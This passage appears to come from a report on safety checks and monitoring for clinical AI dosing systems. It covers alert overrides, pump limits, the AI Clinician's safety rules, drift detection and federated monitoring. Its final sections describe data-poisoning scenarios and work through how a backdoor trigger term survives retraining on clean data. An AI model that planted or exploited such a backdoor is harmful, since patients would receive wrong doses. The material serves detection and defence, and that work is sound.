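Doctors can override most warnings. The preprint review *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) puts the average override rate for interaction warnings at about 80%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million warnings, most of which concerned duplicate drugs. Many overrides are sensible, but *Understanding physicians’ behavior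 toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78% of kidney-related warnings and that only 29% of a sample of these overrides were appropriate. The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* describes a study that found about 31 cases of actual or potential harm per 100 inappropriate overrides of kidney-related warnings, and none after appropriate overrides.

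The software probably stops more than 16% of overdoses, the share obtained by multiplying these rates (80% of overdoses trigger a warning, and doctors heed a fifth of warnings). Most warnings concern ordinary orders, and doctors are more likely to heed a warning about a dose ten times the usual one. In the ward simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, which were extreme.

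A pharmacist then compares the order with the patient's chart and with drug references. This catches some errors, but Classen and colleagues note that the unsafe orders in the hospital test came from real cases in which patients were injured or died despite pharmacist review. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* examined 60 chemotherapy errors. All 25 that began with a doctor's prescription or its transcription reached the patient, and in 18 of them the dose was too high. Because the study covered only known errors, it can't show how many others pharmacists corrected.

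Next, a smart infusion pump checks the dose against a list of limits for each drug. Staff can override a soft limit after confirming the dose, but the pump won't run above a hard limit unless they reprogram it or stop using the limit software. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in a unit for newborns. The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard limit, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. Staff reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after soft-limit warnings, but they overrode 79% of these warnings.

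Pumps are much less effective against smaller errors. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital survey by Husch and colleagues that found 37 wrong infusion rates and 14 wrong drugs. They estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. A stand-alone pump has no access to the doctor's order, so it accepts any rate within the limits.

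Finally, the nurse checks the patient, the drug and the dose against the order. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* notes that errors made when giving a drug are the least likely to be caught before they reach the patient. Checking against the order does not reveal a mistake in the order itself, but the nurse may still recognise an unusual dose or notice that the patient is getting worse.

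The table shows where each check could share an error with the model.

| Check | What it compares the dose with | Possible shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Range and interaction software | Drug database | A hospital may have adjusted the limits to its own habits |
| Kidney software | Drug database and a blood test | A false blood result misleads both |
| Doctor | Own judgement and guidelines | Local habits |
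| Pharmacist | Drug references and the chart | Errors in the chart, local habits |
| Pump | Limits set by the hospital | Local habits |
| Nurse | The order | The wrong dose is already in it |

### Doses that pass every check

The model's recommendation of 7,500 mg of the antibiotic, ten times what the patient needs, would be far above the 2,000 mg limit. The order software should warn the doctor, a pharmacist would probably question the amount, and a pump with a hard limit at 2,000 mg would not run.

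If the model recommends 1,500 mg, the patient gets twice the dose she needs, but that dose is ordinary for someone with healthy kidneys. The allowed dose range has to cover everyone who might receive the drug, so it can't exclude 1,500 mg. Only the kidney check could catch this error automatically, and many hospitals' systems miss such orders. If she needed less because of a gene variant that the software doesn't consider, no automatic check would catch the error. The knowledge graph that researchers used to screen language models wouldn't help, because it records no doses.

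Tighter limits would catch more of these errors, but they would also produce more warnings about correct doses, and doctors already override most warnings.

A wrongly withheld treatment is even harder to catch, because the range software, the pump and the nurse all respond to an order, and here there isn't one. A pharmacist who reviews the whole chart might notice the gap. To catch it automatically, the hospital needs a rule triggered by the patient's condition, such as a warning when blood pressure is dangerously low and nobody is treating it.

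### Safety rules for the AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes rules of this kind for the AI Clinician, which had learned from intensive care records how to treat sepsis. Doctors disagree about the best doses, so the researchers used expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that were probably dangerous, two involving too little treatment and two too much.

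They then counted how often doctors had made these decisions in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III. Blood pressure here is the mean arterial pressure in mm Hg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Data points with this condition | Doctors made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
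| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure and central venous pressure both low | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Blood pressure at least 75, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of fluid retained | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

The original AI Clinician recommended the unsafe decision less often than doctors made it in every situation except the third, where the difference could have been due to chance. Across all four situations, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the system recommended 20,079, about 7% fewer.

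A doctor's recorded decision can break a rule and still be right for the patient, so the doctors' figures may be less alarming than they look. The records don't include the reasons for the decisions. Some patients with untreated low blood pressure were near the end of life, although the team had tried to exclude such patients. Others were relatively well, and their doctors may have chosen to tolerate a low reading. Patients with certain brain haemorrhages may need high blood pressure.

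The team then built the rules into training. They kept the original scoring for survival and death but subtracted 30 points for each unsafe decision in the records, a penalty they chose by trial and error. The retrained system recommended 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors had made. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps for low blood pressure that doctors had left untreated.

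Festor and colleagues conclude that the rules made the system safer with little loss of performance. The system is safer by their own definition of safety, but the evidence on performance is weak. They estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5 points, the new policy at 90 and the doctors' treatment at 0. If the rewards for survival and death were still +100 and −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost no one died, and 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients died. Only 22.5% of patients died in the data used for the original system. The team did not test whether patients who received the unsafe treatments did worse.

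The rules came from experts, so false outcomes in the training records could not have changed them. But a falsified blood pressure could still have hidden a dangerous case. The penalty discourages unsafe decisions but does not block them, which is why nearly 19,000 remained. A separate program that checked each recommendation against the four rules could flag all of them, including those with a good medical reason. Neither approach would catch a moderately wrong dose, because the two rules about overdosing apply only to the highest dose level.

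### What to monitor

Monitoring can reveal errors that look acceptable in one patient but form a pattern across many. For each recommendation, the hospital should log the model's version, the data it received, its advice, the treatment given and the outcome. The log must include advice not to treat, which does not appear in the drug orders. The hospital can then compare outcomes and overrides between groups of patients.

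More overrides in one group may mean that doctors have noticed a fault, but the cause can be trivial. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. A low override rate doesn't prove the advice is good either, because doctors may routinely make the same mistake as the model.

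The hospital should also watch for drift, a change in patients, measurements or practice that makes the model fit less well. If a laboratory adopts a new kidney test, for example, the model may misinterpret every result. Tracking the average of each input and the share of missing values can reveal such changes before patients are harmed. Such tracking would not reveal a model that had been wrong since its introduction, because the inputs would not change.

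Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the model with others, including its earlier versions and other vendors' products. The hospital would first measure how often the models disagree in normal use, then look for a sudden rise in disagreement, especially in one group of patients. If several vendors' current models agree with one another but differ from their older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one vendor's model differs from the rest, it is worth investigating.

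Abtahi and colleagues say that the method has not been validated and that its costs and false alarm rates are unknown. The overall rate of disagreement, like overall accuracy, can hide a fault that affects a small group of patients, so the hospital has to check each group separately. The method fails when the models share the error, as they might if they learned from the same false articles or from records of the same biased care.

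Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to count, and the form should include a question about whether AI advice influenced the decision. But staff can only report incidents they recognise. If a patient deteriorates because the model advised against a treatment, staff may blame the illness.

Checks and monitoring protect patients only if someone can act on the results. A named person, available at night and at weekends, should have the authority to switch the system off or return to an earlier version. The hospital should decide in advance what would justify this and make sure staff can still work without the system. An earlier version isn't necessarily safe, because the same fault may have been present for years.

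### How long harm can go unnoticed

Suppose 5% of patients in a small group normally suffer a certain complication, and a flaw in the model raises this to 10%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It tests only for an increase. The number of patients it needs is approximately:

*n* = [(1.645√(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842√(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 150

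The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen false alarm risk and chance of detection. If the hospital treats 50 such patients a year, it needs three years. In that time, about 15 patients would have the complication instead of seven or eight. If the rate rose only to 7.5%, the hospital would need about 540 patients, or almost 11 years.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the hospital knows the normal rate exactly. If the hospital had to estimate that rate from a comparison group of equal size, it would need about 340 patients in each group. If it monitored 20 groups, it would also get an average of one false alarm each time it tested them all.

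Checking doses can reveal some faults sooner than counting complications, because every treated patient provides a measurement. In the earlier example of a model that recommended 10% too little of a drug for one group, 63 patients from each group were enough to detect the error. At 50 a year, that takes about 15 months.

The other way to save time is to combine data from several hospitals. Ten hospitals that each treat 50 such patients a year would reach 150 in less than four months. In the same period, a single hospital would treat about 15 and expect one or two complications, so it would have no reason for suspicion.

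### Comparing hospitals under privacy law

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law hinders such comparisons. A targeted flaw may harm only a few patients at each hospital, so finding it requires analysing many patients' records. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restrict how hospitals use identifiable records. Abtahi and colleagues say that most hospitals avoid large searches for anomalies because they fear breaking the rules. They add that a hospital needs evidence of an attack to justify a search but can get that evidence only by searching.

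However, they concede that both laws allow hospitals to use data for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and they describe the difficulties as "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". They judge that privacy rules substantially delay detection, but they did not measure the delay.

The argument also fits some attacks better than others. It is strongest for the scenario in which recruited patients recite false symptoms, because staff would have to search for suspicious individuals. That search could affect how a hospital treats a particular person, so the GDPR's limits on automated decisions are relevant. Counting a model's errors in each group, however, involves no decision about any patient. Under HIPAA, health care operations include quality assessment, so a US hospital can normally do this with its own records. The GDPR also allows the use of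 health data to keep health care and medical devices safe, where EU or national law provides for it.

Sharing identifiable records between hospitals is harder to justify, but it is often unnecessary. In federated monitoring, each hospital counts its own cases and shares only the totals, such as 15 patients in the group and two complications. A coordinator adds the totals and applies the test to the sum. The hospitals must first agree on what counts as a complication and who belongs to the group. Very small numbers might identify someone with a rare disease, so the hospitals may have to wait for larger totals or use encryption that shows the coordinator only the sum. Such encryption protects patients but can hide a flaw confined to one hospital.

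Abtahi and colleagues suggest that national authorities in the European Health Data Space, an EU programme for sharing health data, could look for anomalies together in this way. They give no results from a working system.

### When a hospital suspects bad data

With no confirmed attack on a clinical AI system to learn from, a hospital has to base its response on how these systems work. A reasonable sequence is:

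1. **Protect patients and preserve the evidence.** Stop using the suspect advice, then save the model, its training data, the cleaning scripts, the access logs, any retrieval documents and the log of recommendations. Retraining first could overwrite the version that investigators need.
2. **Look for the cause.** Run the affected cases through an earlier version and, if possible, a model trained without the suspect records. Check for wrong inputs and false retrieval documents too, since these need a different repair.
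3. **Find the affected patients.** Search the log for everyone whose advice the fault could have changed. Include patients whose doctors rejected the recommendation, because it may still have shifted the dose, and those whom the model advised not to treat.
4. **Notify people.** Tell the treating clinicians first, so that they can correct current doses. Then inform harmed patients, the supplier, other hospitals that use the model and the authorities, as the law requires.
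5. **Repair and retest.** Correct or remove the bad records, retrain the model and repeat the silent trial, with extra tests on the affected group.

Bad records can be hard to remove completely. A developer may have copied a false record several times, as the San Diego team did with extreme tacrolimus levels, or used false values to calculate the median that fills gaps in other records. The faulty model may also have led to new bad data. If doctors followed its advice and under-treated a group of patients, those patients' charts now contain accurate records of bad care, and a model trained on them could learn to recommend under-treatment again.

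Even after the developer has removed every bad record, the result depends on where retraining starts. A simple dosing model with a backdoor shows why:

predicted dose = *wx* + *vt*

Here *x* is the patient's ordinary data, *w* is its weight, and *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The model has learned to add an extra dose *v*, say 20 mg, when the trigger is present. Ordinary training changes *v* in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by *t*. In clean records *t* is always 0, so *v* stays at 20 mg however long training continues, and the next patient with the trigger still gets a recommendation that is 20 mg too high. A new model that starts with *v* at zero and is trained only on clean records never learns to add the extra dose.

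Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor in a large neural network because the same parameters serve many purposes, but Goh and colleagues warn that it isn't guaranteed to remove the backdoor. Retraining from scratch on clean data is safer, but a hospital that bought its base model usually can't do this and may have to replace the model.

If the cause is biased care, there may be no false records to remove. The developer then needs a better label, data from patients who received better care, or a system that doesn't advise on that treatment.
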